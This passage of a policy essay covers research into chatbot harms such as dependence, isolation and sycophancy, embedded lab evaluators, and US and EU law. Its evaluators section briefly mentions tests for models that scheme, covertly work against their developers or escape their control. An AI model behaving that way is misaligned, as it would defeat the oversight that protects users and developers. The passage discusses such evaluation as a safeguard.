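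Giving outside researchers access to data would reduce reliance on leaks and lawsuits. Linthicum argues that companies have the data and academics have the independence. Privacy is the main objection, and it is stronger here than it was for Facebook, because people tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. But researchers could study most questions about mood or isolation without reading conversations, by using survey answers, hours of use and a label for which version each person had. The company could still steer the work by choosing what to share, as one observer thought Meta had done with the 2020 election studies.

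The largest gap in the record is the false alarms that never reach a newspaper or a court. Publishing the forecasts that failed would fill that gap and show which teams deserve to be believed. Companies have little reason to do this voluntarily, since every published forecast would embarrass either the person who gave the warning or the executive who ignored it. Staff might also start forecasting only what they were sure of. A company could limit both problems by publishing all its forecasts a year late and without names.

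### Evaluators inside the labs

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access, mostly to study dangers other than social harms. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilots concern alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and METR will study misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use", which excludes the public's experience of them. The outside tests that OpenAI describes for GPT-5 covered subjects such as scheming, laboratory work and cyberattacks.

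None of these assignments is about loneliness, dependence or bad personal advice. Transluce's comes closest, since it will review OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation. The companies have some reason to prioritize this way, because a model that escaped its developers' control could do far more damage than one that flatters people. But flattery and attachment are already affecting users, and psychologists and clinicians are the people qualified to study them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes a similar arrangement with METR and says evaluators need expertise in what frontier models can do. That expertise is of limited help in studying how a lonely user fares over six months.

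The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI could serve as a starting point for research on social harms. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff get six weeks, take no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access the company refused. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential material, and they can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. That last rule would seriously hamper assessing a companion before release, because every unreleased product is internal. Sam Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

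### What the law asks for

No US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in November 2026. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into how seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, test and monitor their AI companions' effects on young people. Such an inquiry can show what companies know, but it doesn't require them to investigate further.

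California's companion chatbot law, passed in 2025, requires operators to adopt and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide. From 2027 they must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count has the same weakness as OpenAI's figure for hotlines, since an operator whose chatbot refers everyone will look diligent. The law does not require a study of dependence or isolation before release.

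The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer to a pre-deployment risk assessment. It requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess serious risks, including risks to minors and mental well-being, every year and before they introduce features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Outside auditors check compliance, and approved researchers can apply for data. But lawmakers wrote the act with public platforms in mind, so it doesn't automatically cover every chatbot. Companies also write their own assessments, so the quality of the evidence matters, and a careless auditor could accept a long list of risks with no randomized comparison.

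Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care that would require companies to take precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The group argues that OpenAI could probably have caught the missed crisis referrals under such a law. This is plausible because a few hundred scripted messages were enough to reveal them. The same argument would be much less plausible for isolation.

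Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a confusing patchwork of laws, and prefers parental controls, research funding, industry standards and narrow safeguards, including some for children's conversations about suicide. Some of that caution is reasonable, since Instagram's hidden like counts and TikTok's reminder show that a sensible-looking remedy can achieve almost nothing. But a duty to test is compatible with most of what Ambrose wants, because it bans no feature and would help lawmakers learn which safeguards work. Relying on industry standards alone is harder to justify because the companies ignored so many of their own staff.

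### When research becomes evidence

Any practice that produces better evidence of harm also gives plaintiffs a stronger case. Meta's surveys and experiments have featured in lawsuits that cost it billions of dollars. A rival that never ran such studies would have had less to hand over, so company lawyers have a reason to advise against them.

If every large chatbot company had to do the same basic research, none would gain an advantage by avoiding it, but they would still be tempted to design studies too small to find anything. The rule would therefore have to specify the smallest effect that a study must be able to detect. A threshold of 0.06 SD would be demanding but feasible for a company with millions of users.

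Lawmakers could also limit how plaintiffs use such research. But a company might then label every damaging memo as protected research, and the public would lose its main source of knowledge about products like Instagram. A narrower protection would cover only studies that a company registered before starting and published whatever the result. Plaintiffs could still use as evidence the harm itself, any decision to ignore the findings, and ordinary emails, such as the one asking Epic to leave voice chat off.
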